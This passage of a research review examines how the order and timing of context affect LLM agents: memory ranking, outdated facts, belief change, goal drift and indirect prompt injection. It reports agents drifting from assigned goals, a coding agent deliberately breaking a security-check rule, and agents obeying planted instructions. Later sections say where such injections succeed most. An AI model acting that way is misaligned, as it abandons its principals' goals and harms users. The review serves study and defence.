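Keeping the original records avoids these losses, but the agent then has to find the right ones. Many systems rank records by combining relevance with age. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical formula:

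score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−λΔt)

Similarity measures how closely a record matches the current question, Δt is the time since the agent last used the record, λ sets how fast the record's score falls, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose α is 0.7, λ is 0.1 per hour, and the agent searches for the cause of the errors. The last column shows the scores if the two records had arrived in the opposite order.

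| Record | Similarity | Age | Score | Score with ages swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old servers return the same errors | 0.80 | 20 hours | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| The release changed the cache | 0.70 | 2 hours | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The record about the old servers matches the question better, but it ranks second because it is older. If the software retrieves only one record, the order of arrival determines which clue the agent sees.

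This formula can also produce a primacy effect, because using a record resets its age. If the agent had looked up the old-server record an hour ago, that record would score 0.83 and rank first. A record that is useful early can therefore stay near the top while other records' scores fall. In a 20-round test of a related design, *CAMeR* (2026), regularly used records kept weights of 0.92 to 1.0, while unused ones fell to 0.818.

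Formulas like this go back to Generative Agents, a 2023 system by Park and colleagues in which language models played the residents of a simulated town. It retrieved memories by recency, importance and relevance, according to *TEPA* (2026). Applying one decay rate to every memory can work badly, because some facts never go out of date. In a simulated test in *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), uniform decay lowered a measure of ranking quality, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.274 to 0.015, mostly because it ranked permanent facts too low.

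Newer designs use a memory's age more selectively. *EngramRAG* (2026) initially sets the decay rate for events at 800 times the rate for facts about a person's identity. *MEMTIER* (2026) ignores age when a record's wording closely matches the question, and *EvolveMem* (2026) makes decay optional. Commercial assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now rewrite users' stored memories in the background to keep them current, according to *Supersede* (2026). These systems are closed, so outside researchers cannot easily check whether the order of events affects what the assistants keep.

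### Facts that change over time

A search by similarity alone has no way to favor the current version of a fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which cycling team Peter Sagan rode for. The search ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first in 92.5% of cases.

However, this fix made one of the two models that answered from the results less accurate. When the results showed no dates, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, while GLM-4.6's rose from 61.1% to 67.7%. Reversing the order in which Qwen read the same results turned the 22.9-point loss from date sorting into a 13.9-point gain. A likely reason is that the sorting put the newest fact first, whereas logs and conversations usually put the newest item last, so Qwen may have taken the last version it read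 to be the current one. When each result included its year, both models reached at least 94% accuracy with the same sorting.

Another option is to overwrite the old version of a fact. Qwen was then 97.9% accurate, and changing the order of the results made no difference. The software must, however, recognise that two sentences describe the same fact. A method that matched full names put the current version first in 97.2% of cases, but in only 16.9% when later sentences used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

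Even a system that recognises an update may fail to use it. Graphiti, an open-source memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as outdated, but its default search ignored the marks. When the search took the marks into account, Qwen's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. In a test of another system, *SAGE* (2026), 36 of 39 errors on changed facts occurred because the newest record was stored but not among the top ten results. *STALE* (2026), which tested 400 conflicts between old and new information, found that the models themselves could recognise a memory as outdated and still not apply the update.

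### When newer information should replace older information

These tests reward an agent for preferring the newest version, which is right for a question about someone's current team. Whether that preference is also an order effect depends on how the memory system identifies the newest version. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues used 470 questions about histories of 38 to 62 conversations and kept only the last eight conversations to arrive in each history. Accuracy was 20.6% when the conversations arrived in their original order and 8.1% when they arrived in reverse. The largest drop, 39 percentage points, was on questions about facts that had changed.

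Preferring recent conversations was correct for those questions, but this memory selected them by order of arrival instead of date. An agent makes the same error when it reports whichever disk reading it opened last. Selecting by date would have kept the same eight conversations both times. Tests of changing facts can distinguish selection by date from selection by arrival if they shuffle the order of arrival without changing the dates.

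Evidence about a past event needs different treatment. The errors on the old servers weaken the case against the release, but they do not make the time of the release outdated. If the software treats the two as conflicting versions of one fact and keeps only the later one, it turns evidence into an update and creates a recency effect. *MoM* (2026) criticises systems that settle conflicts by timestamp and argues for storing an unresolved conflict as a conflict. (Explicit records of beliefs, covered later, take this idea further.)

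### BeliefShift

People's opinions change too, and an assistant that remembers them has to tell a real change from a passing remark. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,400 simulated histories, each with 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values or products. Between conversations, the simulated user might keep an opinion, revise it because of new evidence, contradict an earlier statement, or face conversational pressure without new evidence. Human annotators scored the user's opinions from −1 to +1 after each conversation, and seven models from 2024 were tested on predicting those scores. The models were given either the current conversation alone or that conversation plus the five most relevant earlier ones.

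Revision accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the size of the user's actual change. If a user moves from 0.2 to 0.8 and the model predicts 0.65, the error is 0.15, the change is 0.6, and the score is 0.75. Retrieving earlier conversations raised revision accuracy by an average of 0.09 and the score for handling contradictions by 0.07, but raised resistance to unsupported change by only about 0.01. Myakala and colleagues conclude that retrieval improves memory but not judgement, and that models that track real changes well are bad at resisting false ones.

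| Model, with retrieval | Revision accuracy | Resistance to unsupported change | Evidence sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | +0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | +0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.70 | 0.69 | +0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | +0.19 |

The claimed trade-off is weak. It appears among the top three models, but the two scores rise together among the other four, and Llama 3 8B scored lowest of all seven on both measures. The resistance score is also flawed. It is 1 minus the average similarity between the direction of the model's change and that of the user's actual change. The published formula gives a perfect score whenever the user's opinion does not move, whatever the model predicts.

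Evidence sensitivity is more useful. It is the share of conversations with new evidence in which the model changed its estimate, minus the same share for conversations with pressure but no evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63, so it updated 63 percentage points more often when there was evidence. This shows that a model can distinguish the two situations to some extent. It doesn't show that the model would reach the same estimate if the same evidence came in a different order, because BeliefShift does not reorder the evidence. BeliefShift also measures how well models track a user's opinions, which is separate from how the models' own opinions shift as context accumulates.

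### Full history, retrieval or structured memory

An agent that tests many hypotheses has to decide how much of its past to consult before testing each new one. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this in AutoDiscovery, a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them by running code. AutoDiscovery counts a result as a surprise if it moves the model's belief by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If earlier findings already point to a result, that result should move the model's belief less when the model remembers those findings.

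GPT-5-mini gave its beliefs on 200 hypotheses per run, with three runs on each of five datasets. Without memory of earlier findings, it averaged 85.1 surprises.

| What the model read before each hypothesis | Surprises avoided | Surprises left |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier findings | – | 85.1 |
| All earlier findings | 28.2 | 56.9 |
| The 25 most similar findings | 31.8 | 53.3 |
| Findings selected and merged by Mem0 | 23.5 | 61.6 |

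Retrieving the 25 most similar findings worked slightly better than reading the full history, and both worked better than Mem0, a structured memory that extracts and merges information as it arrives. In longer runs of 800 hypotheses, reading the full history used 8.45 times as many tokens as retrieval and still left more surprises. Retrieving five findings worked about as well as retrieving 25, while retrieving one or 50 worked worse.

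Memory also misled the model at times. With 25 findings in memory, the model avoided 53.5% of the original surprises but had new ones equal to 16% of the original number. Fewer surprises do not necessarily mean more accurate beliefs, because surprise is measured against the model's own belief after the test.

Agarwal and colleagues did not vary the order of the findings, so their results do not show which format has the smallest order effect. The designs do suggest where order could matter. For a fixed set of findings, a search by similarity alone selects the same 25 whatever order they arrived in, so order can matter only through how the software lists them in the prompt. The full history includes every finding, but each one's position depends on when it arrived. Mem0 has an additional risk because it determines how to merge each finding before the later ones arrive.

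## How the course of a task shifts opinions and goals

The material that builds up in an agent's context can change its opinions and goals as well as its beliefs about facts. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to find the cause of server errors without interrupting sales. After reading a dozen essays about failed software releases, the agent may say that companies should release software less often, which is a change of opinion. If managers keep emailing it about the cost of servers, it may start shutting servers down to save money. Researchers call this goal drift, the movement of an agent's behaviour away from the goal it received. If the engineer instead explains at step 40 that "errors" meant only failed payments, the goal stays the same but the agent understands it better.

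A good argument can justify a new opinion, and a clarification should change how an agent understands its task. But goal drift is usually a fault, because nobody with the authority to change the goal has done so.

### Opinions before and after a conversation or a book

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured models' opinions before and after the models talked or read. They measured stated beliefs by asking each model to support or oppose a position, such as a ban on single-use plastics. They measured beliefs shown in action by giving the model a task in which its choice implied a position, such as choosing between plastic and reusable utensils.

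In each debate, two models argued opposite sides of a question. The questions covered 30 moral dilemmas, such as whether to move a ventilator to a patient with a better chance of survival, and 30 requests that some models refuse as unsafe. In the reading experiments, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, then answered 51 survey questions on political issues. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's position changed.

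| Model | Debate, stated | Debate, in action | Reading, stated | Reading, in action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |

One-sided persuasion had an even larger effect on GPT-5, whose stated beliefs changed in 72.7% of cases when the other model relied on facts. Web research had a smaller effect than reading, changing 1.7–10.8% of stated beliefs. Geng and colleagues think this is because the research agents kept only short excerpts and summaries of what they found.

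Some of these changes may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. But stated beliefs moved towards the politics of the text, and chance cannot easily explain why progressive texts made mostly progressive models even more progressive. Random changes would have made these models look more conservative. For example, if a model gives conservative answers to 20% of the questions and a random 10% of its answers flip, the conservative share rises to 26%.

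In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that more capable models often change their beliefs more. The table only partly supports this, because GPT-5 changed the most in debate but less than Claude 4 Sonnet after reading. Grok 4 only read conservative philosophy in its context, and its weights stayed the same, though the article describes it as having been trained on the text.

Political and moral questions rarely have an agreed answer, so these changes are not necessarily mistakes. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested choices that do have a correct answer. Five open models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Some first read reviews of features not on the list, such as packaging. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19.2 percentage points and criticism raised it by 17.1, so mentioning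 the product mattered far more than whether the review praised or criticized it.

Newer models were also easy to influence in a test of everyday workplace decisions, such as whether to check something once more. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option 50.5% of the time with no extra text, but only 0.5% of the time after reading about defects and delays elsewhere. Some of that caution may be sensible, so the product test is clearer evidence of error.

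### Why early change is not yet an order effect

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of persuasion from two to ten rounds with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A tester who asked for the model's opinion at rounds 4 and 10 might see no difference and miss a growing change in its actions.

Other studies also find that models' opinions shift early, though not in every kind of conversation. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models over three turns of persuasion, and the first turn had the largest effect. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 conversations turn by turn. Models debating a user conceded points from the first turn, but models asked directly for their opinion usually began neutral and gave way gradually. *To Manipulate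 or Not* (2026) reports that a model can accept a particular argument while changing its overall position less.

Most of the change in a model's answers can come early even when every round of argument is equally persuasive. Suppose 70% of the answers are open to change, and each round changes 40% of the open answers that have not yet changed. Then 45% of all answers have changed after two rounds, 61% after four and 70% after ten. The change slows because fewer answers are left to change, so early change does not show that early arguments carry more weight.

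Geng and colleagues varied the amount and kind of context, but not its order. They compared readings of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer extracts from conservative books generally changed more beliefs, while any effect from progressive books appeared early. To test order, researchers could shuffle the chapters of one book or present ten fixed arguments in several orders. The arguments would have to be fixed because in a live debate they would change with the order, as the simulated doctors' notes did.

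One result from Geng and colleagues hints that the order of a long text might matter little. They removed the sentences most closely related to each survey question, up to 200 per question, and the models' beliefs still shifted, by amounts that were not consistently larger or smaller. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific facts, and shuffling the chapters would keep much of that framing. But this test used only ten survey questions, and a sentence can support a political position without resembling the question about it.

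In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models judge 15 appeal cases that had divided human judges, and varied the order of the arguments. Such cases suit an order test because both answers are defensible, so a small change in belief can reverse the verdict. But the models read the facts and both sides' arguments in a single prompt, so this design varies only the arguments' position in the context.

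### Keeping a goal under pressure

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing one quarter, it received news and prices and then bought or sold stocks. Over 30 steps, it received articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no direct instruction to switch. For instance, an agent minimising emissions might read that better returns would help pension funds.

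The drift score compares runs with and without this pressure:

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal, without pressure − same share, with pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. If it rises, the score is 0.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case. The four models dated from 2024. The two more capable ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, responded most to the stronger wording. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the models interpreted a brief instruction.

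In a harder version, the agent had a temporary goal of maximising profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and drift increased with the length of the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost none, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. The models were generally better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones.

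A longer temporary phase puts more text between the goal and the current step, but it also adds examples of the agent pursuing profit. To separate the two, Arike and colleagues replaced the phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower on almost every measure, so the amount of context explains little of the drift. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift rose with the number of these exchanges. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. But an agent that copies random text buys nothing, and the score counts this as drift even though the agent has not adopted another goal.

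*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson et al., 2026) found drift in more realistic work. Agents completed 12 programming tasks under a rule, such as skipping a repeated security check to save time, while comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini deliberately broke the security-check rule in none of its ten runs at first, but in all ten by the ninth task. The tasks came in random order, so harder tasks at the end cannot explain the rise. By then, though, the context was longer and contained more comments arguing for security, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

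The effect also depended on which value the pressure favored. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes gave up speed or convenience for security, but hardly ever the reverse. Grok Code Fast 1, however, abandoned privacy under pressure in some runs. An attacker could plant comments of this kind.

### Taking over another agent's history

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, drifted from its goal of maximising profits, while all the others kept to it for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations.

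Each newer model then took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted from the goal over the previous 30 steps. The agent still had instructions to maximise profits, and the pressure continued. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, although neither had drifted on its own. With reasoning switched on, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully.

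The same model, with the same instructions, kept its goal when it built up its own history and often lost it when it received GPT-4o-mini's. This is good evidence that an agent's history can affect its later behavior. After seeing a record of 30 quarters of green investment and news articles praising it, a model may infer that green investment is the fund's goal. Each further green purchase then adds another example to copy.

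The experiment shows how an order effect on goals could arise, although it does not test order, because the two histories contain different actions. If a persuasive email at step 2 leads the agent to buy the wrong stock, that purchase remains in the context for the next 28 steps, whereas the same email at step 29 has almost no time to influence anything. To test this, researchers would need to send the same emails in different orders and compare the final portfolios.

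Some of the drift after a takeover also comes from the portfolio itself. The score in these experiments is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that do not) / total money

Suppose GPT-4o-mini has put 30 equal quarterly budgets into the wrong stocks, and its successor puts the next ten into the right ones but sells nothing. If prices stay the same, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (10 − 30)/40 = 0.75, even though every new purchase was correct. Menon and colleagues saw something similar when they combined the takeover with a temporary goal. Most models bought the right stocks but kept the old ones.

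The drift was partly due to unclear instructions. When the instructions stated that the budget included money already invested, GPT-5-mini's remaining drift after the takeover disappeared. Other models improved slightly or not at all. Some apparent goal drift therefore occurs because a model misunderstands a goal that hasn't changed.

An agent's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each agent pursued profits for 15 steps, and the researchers then edited its original instructions to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. With reasoning on, Claude usually switched too, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

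This test separates a text's position in the context from the step at which the agent first reads it. The new goal is at the start of the context, but the agent first sees it at step 16, after a history that contradicts it. No message announces the change, so the agent has to notice the mismatch itself.

History mattered less in a simulated emergency room, where agents had instructions to put insured patients first but received messages urging them to put the sickest first. Every newer model except Qwen3-235B recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. A queue also clears as doctors see patients, whereas a bad investment stays until the agent sells it.

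### Whether drift levels off

If each departure from a goal makes the next one more likely, drift might be expected to keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it levels off instead. They tested three open models on short tasks such as playing a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard. At each turn t, they compared the probabilities that the model and GPT-4.1 gave to possible next tokens. Their measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence Dₜ, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They describe its course with a recurrence, an equation that gives each value from the one before:

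Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic tendency to move away from GPT-4.1 or back towards it, ηₜ is random variation, and δₜ is the effect of a reminder. Drift levels off at the value D* where the average change is zero. To estimate D*, the team fitted a straight line to the changes:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ, so D* = −a/b

For Llama 3.1 70B in a writing task, a was 15.507 and b was −1.049, so D* is about 14.8. Because b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. The team interprets this as a force restoring the model to its usual level.

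The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band, which is evidence against rapid growth over a few turns. The evidence for a restoring force is weaker, because purely random variation around a fixed average would also produce a slope b near −1. If b is exactly −1, the equation reduces to Dₜ₊₁ = a plus random variation, so each turn's divergence is independent of the last. The fitted slopes without reminders were between −0.96 and −1.43. Noisy estimates can similarly make a rational agent appear to overreact in the martingale test.

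One of the fitted lines contradicts the claim that drift levels off. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.444, so the distance from D* is multiplied by 1 + b, or −1.444, at every turn. The model would therefore swing from one side of D* to the other in ever larger steps. This probably reflects a poor estimate more than real behaviour, because each conversation had so few turns.

The results for reminders are more useful in practice. In the customer conversations, the team restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6–12%, and a judging model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In the writing task, D* fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. Reminders may help because they put the goal near the end of the context, where models tend to use information well, or because they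 repeat it. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

These findings are compatible with the trading results because divergence from GPT-4.1 reflects style as well as goals, and the conversations were much shorter than the trading runs. Drift can also level off at a very bad value. Once GPT-5 mini was breaking its rule in every run, its violation rate could not rise further.

### When the agent learns what the user wants

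Users often leave something out of their instructions and add it later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested this by revealing instructions in pieces over several turns. Across six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average than when they received all the instructions at once. They made early assumptions about what the user wanted, produced complete answers too soon, and then relied on those answers.

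*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. It argues that making an early guess is not simply a mistake, and that the simulated users in the original tests did not correct wrong guesses as a real user might. Rewriting the input to make the user's intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance. Both studies compare one message with many, so neither isolates the effect of learning the same fact earlier or later.

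In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of timing by removing one piece of information from a task's instructions and supplying it in a later user message. The message came 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the number of actions the agent normally took with full instructions. The agent could not ask for the missing information. The table shows the results when this information concerned the goal, such as what the agent should produce. Each score is the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

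| Benchmark | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents given goal information early did almost as well as those given full instructions, but by 70% of the way through a task, the information no longer helped. The tasks took only 6–20 actions, so the 10% mark is the first or second action. The result comes from only 18 combinations of task and model.

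The other benchmarks do not show the same steep decline. On TheAgentCompany, scores were low throughout and timing made no clear difference. On SWE-Bench Pro, goal information still helped when it arrived 90% of the way through the task, with a score of 0.71 compared with 0.46 without it. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than never asking.

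Other kinds of information lost their value more slowly. When the agent initially lacked information about which data to use, the MCP-Atlas score was 0.46 if it learned this 10% of the way through the task, 0.36 if it learned it halfway through, and 0.33 if it never did. Gulati and colleagues suggest that agents can partly work out such details by exploring, whereas the goal affects almost everything they do.

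In these tests, the same information led to different results depending on when it arrived, but the agents did not necessarily reason badly. An agent that learns near the end of a task that a report should use fiscal quarters may understand the correction but have already built the wrong table. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0% when the message came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. A tester could separate lost work from poor understanding by asking the agent to restate the goal after the correction, or by letting it start again with the correction in its context.

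Gulati and colleagues also measured when models ask for missing information unprompted, using 100 sessions per model on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On MCP-Atlas, goal information had lost most of its benefit by the halfway point. But on TheAgentCompany, the timing of goal information hardly affected success, so these sessions do not show that asking late made the models less successful.

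## Manipulation that depends on when the agent meets it

An attacker can also shift an agent's beliefs and goals. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads as it works, such as a web page, an email or a log entry. The user neither writes nor sees these instructions. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Several recent studies measure how this rate changes with when and where the agent encounters the planted text.

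Whether late text is more dangerous depends on what "late" means. Suppose an attacker can write one entry in a log that the agent investigating the server errors will read. The entry can be late in three ways:

- **Late in the task:** the agent opens the log at step 60 instead of step 3.
- **Late in the document:** the entry is the log's last line instead of its first.
- **Close to the decision:** the agent reads little or nothing between the entry and the action the attacker wants.

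The last line of a log that the agent opens at step 3 is early in the task but late in the document. It can also be very close to a decision, because the agent chooses what to do after every tool result. If an attacker planted the line to get an email sent, and the agent can send one at any time, the line is as close to that decision at step 3 as it would be at step 60. But if the attacker wants a rollback that the agent can perform only at the end, a line read at step 3 has to still influence the agent after everything it reads in between.

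The planted text also has to get through two stages. The agent must read it (exposure) and then act on it (compliance):

attack success rate = share of runs in which the agent reads the text × share of those runs in which it complies

Moving the text can change either share, and a success rate alone does not reveal which one changed.

### When agents finish before reading the text

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 short office tasks and planted a prompt injection in one of the first five tool results. The attack's success rate fell from 60% to zero as the injection appeared later in the sequence.

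| Tool result with the planted text | Attack success rate | Agents that got that far | Agents that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 18 of 20 | 12 of 18 |
| Second | 20% | 7 of 20 | 4 of 7 |
| Third | 10% | 7 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
| Fourth | 0% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 1 |

Most of the agents finished the task before they reached the planted text. In one task, the user asked about the week's meetings, and the agent read the calendar and answered without opening the contact list that held the text. If compliance had stayed at 12 in 18, the fall in exposure alone would have lowered the manipulation's success rate from 60% to 23% at the second result, close to the actual 20%. No task needed more than three tools, so the zeros for the fourth and fifth results are weak evidence about longer tasks.

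Compliance fell from four agents when the planted text was in the second result to two when it was in the third. Exposure cannot explain this drop, because seven agents reached the text in each case, but with so few agents it could easily be chance. The exposure counts are approximate, since Rashidi inferred them from the number of tool calls, and in one run the agent called the tool with the planted text first, out of the expected order.

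Claude Haiku 4.5 did not comply at any position. When the text was in the first tool result, the model called no tools in 9 of the 20 tasks, so it couldn't have read the text. It used at least one tool in the other 11. A 0% success rate for the manipulation can therefore include tasks the model failed to start as well as tasks in which it resisted.

Rashidi suggests concentrating protection on the first tool result because 12 of the 18 successful attacks came through it. This might help with very short tasks if attackers spread their text evenly over the steps. But an attacker who knew about the protection would plant the text somewhere else.

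### Early and late steps

To test whether the step itself matters, researchers need to count only the runs in which the agent read the planted text. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this by checking that the text appeared word for word in what the agent had retrieved. In one office task, GPT-5.4 had to read a GitHub comment, a Slack message, a wiki page and an issue ticket. The team ran the task in all 24 possible reading orders, so each source came first, second, third and last equally often. They planted the text in one source at a time, for 1,440 runs in total.

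The agent complied in 6.8% of runs when the affected source came first, 3.5% when it came second, 5.4% when it came third and 4.9% when it came last. The rates show no clear trend, and their 95% intervals overlap. This is evidence against a large effect of reading order, but it comes from one task with only four sources. With so few compliant runs, the test could also miss a real difference such as that between 3.5% and 6.8%.

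By contrast, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolHazard* that attacks consistently succeeded more often when the text was planted earlier. Their tasks averaged about 16 steps, and they planted the text at the earliest point where the agent would meet it, the second earliest, or a random one. However, they tested only one type of attack, and their success rate may include runs in which the agent never read the text, because they chose places the agent had reached in a run without an attack, and an agent can take a different route the next time.

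In this test, changing the step at which the agent read the attacker's text also changed the source of that text. The earliest place might be a customer's note and the second a product description, and an agent may trust one more than the other. An agent that reads the text early also has more steps left to carry out the attacker's task. The result is useful for deciding where to place protection in similar systems, but it doesn't show that agents are more compliant at the start of a task.

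An older test, *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), examined agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. The planted text appeared either in the first screenshot, for example as the first email in an inbox, or in a later one. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable when the text appeared later, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it appeared first.

Moving a message from the top of an inbox to the bottom changes both its place in the list and the step at which the agent reads it, so the two models may have been responding to different things. Chance may also have contributed, because in the main experiments the share of Email attacks that Sonnet 3.7 attempted had a standard deviation of 13.9 percentage points over three runs.

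These results conflict less than they seem to. Rashidi's decline comes mostly from lower exposure, meaning that fewer agents read the text, and Mou and colleagues' early advantage may come partly from exposure and partly from the choice of source. When Guo and colleagues held the sources constant and counted only agents that had read the text, they found no clear effect of the step at which it appeared. So text at a late step is often less dangerous overall because fewer agents reach it, but there is no good evidence that an agent that reads it there is more or less vulnerable.

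It is also unclear whether agents become easier to manipulate as context accumulates. In Guo and colleagues' programming tests, agents that had read the planted text complied in 23.8% of runs with a single task, 12.2% with two or three tasks combined, and 10.7% with four or five. If long contexts weakened resistance, compliance would be expected to rise. But the longer runs also contained different work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of context.

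### The end of a document

The evidence that late text has more influence is stronger when "late" means near the end of a document or tool result. Guo and colleagues put the same text at the start, middle or end of each source and measured how often agents complied after reading it.

| Type of work | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (banking, travel, messages) | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
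| Office software | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |

Manipulation worked best when placed at the end in all three settings, but the advantage in programming was only 0.4 points, too small to support the pattern. Mou and colleagues likewise found that, within tool results, text in the last field succeeded more often than text in earlier fields. These findings fit with how many models tend to make the best use of information at the end of their context.

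These experiments don't show whether planted text has an advantage because it is at the end of a document or because it is close to the decision. The last line of a log is also the last thing the agent reads before choosing its next command. Researchers could keep the planted text on the last line but make the agent read a second, harmless result before it can act. If the advantage disappeared, closeness to the decision would be the likelier explanation.

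The kind of source that contains planted text can matter much more than the text's position within it. GPT-5.4 followed planted text in a project's documentation 2.6 times as often as the same text in code or data files. For one harmful request, compliance was 86% when the text was in the main documentation file and 30% when it was in a data file. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, because agents behave as if they trust some parts of their surroundings more than others.

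Timing could still explain some of that difference. Agents in the programming tasks had instructions to look over the project and its documentation before starting, so they probably read the documentation early. The test with 24 reading orders can't rule this out for programming because it used office software.

The user's request also affects how often an agent attempts an attacker's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 96.7% of cases when Cao and colleagues asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.7% when they asked it to summarise them. Replying already involves sending messages, so an added request to send something fits that task better.

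In most of the failed attacks in Guo and colleagues' tool-use tests, the agent did not openly refuse. When GPT-4o read the text and the attack failed, it carried on with its task in 81.3% of cases and explicitly refused in 0.7%. In the rest, it tried to do what the attacker wanted but failed. GPT-5.4 ignored the text in 66.8% of failed attacks and refused in 33.2%. An agent that ignored a request in one place may therefore not have recognised it as an attack, and may follow it in another.

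Placement makes little difference to a model that almost never complies. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 complied with the same fixed attack text in at most 2.6% of runs in any setting, while Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in about two thirds of runs in programming and office software. But a low compliance rate on one known text does not prove that a model is safe. In 30 test cases, attacks written by a model trained for that purpose succeeded against GPT-5.4 33.3% of the time, while three standard texts in the same places never succeeded.

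### Manipulation spread over many steps

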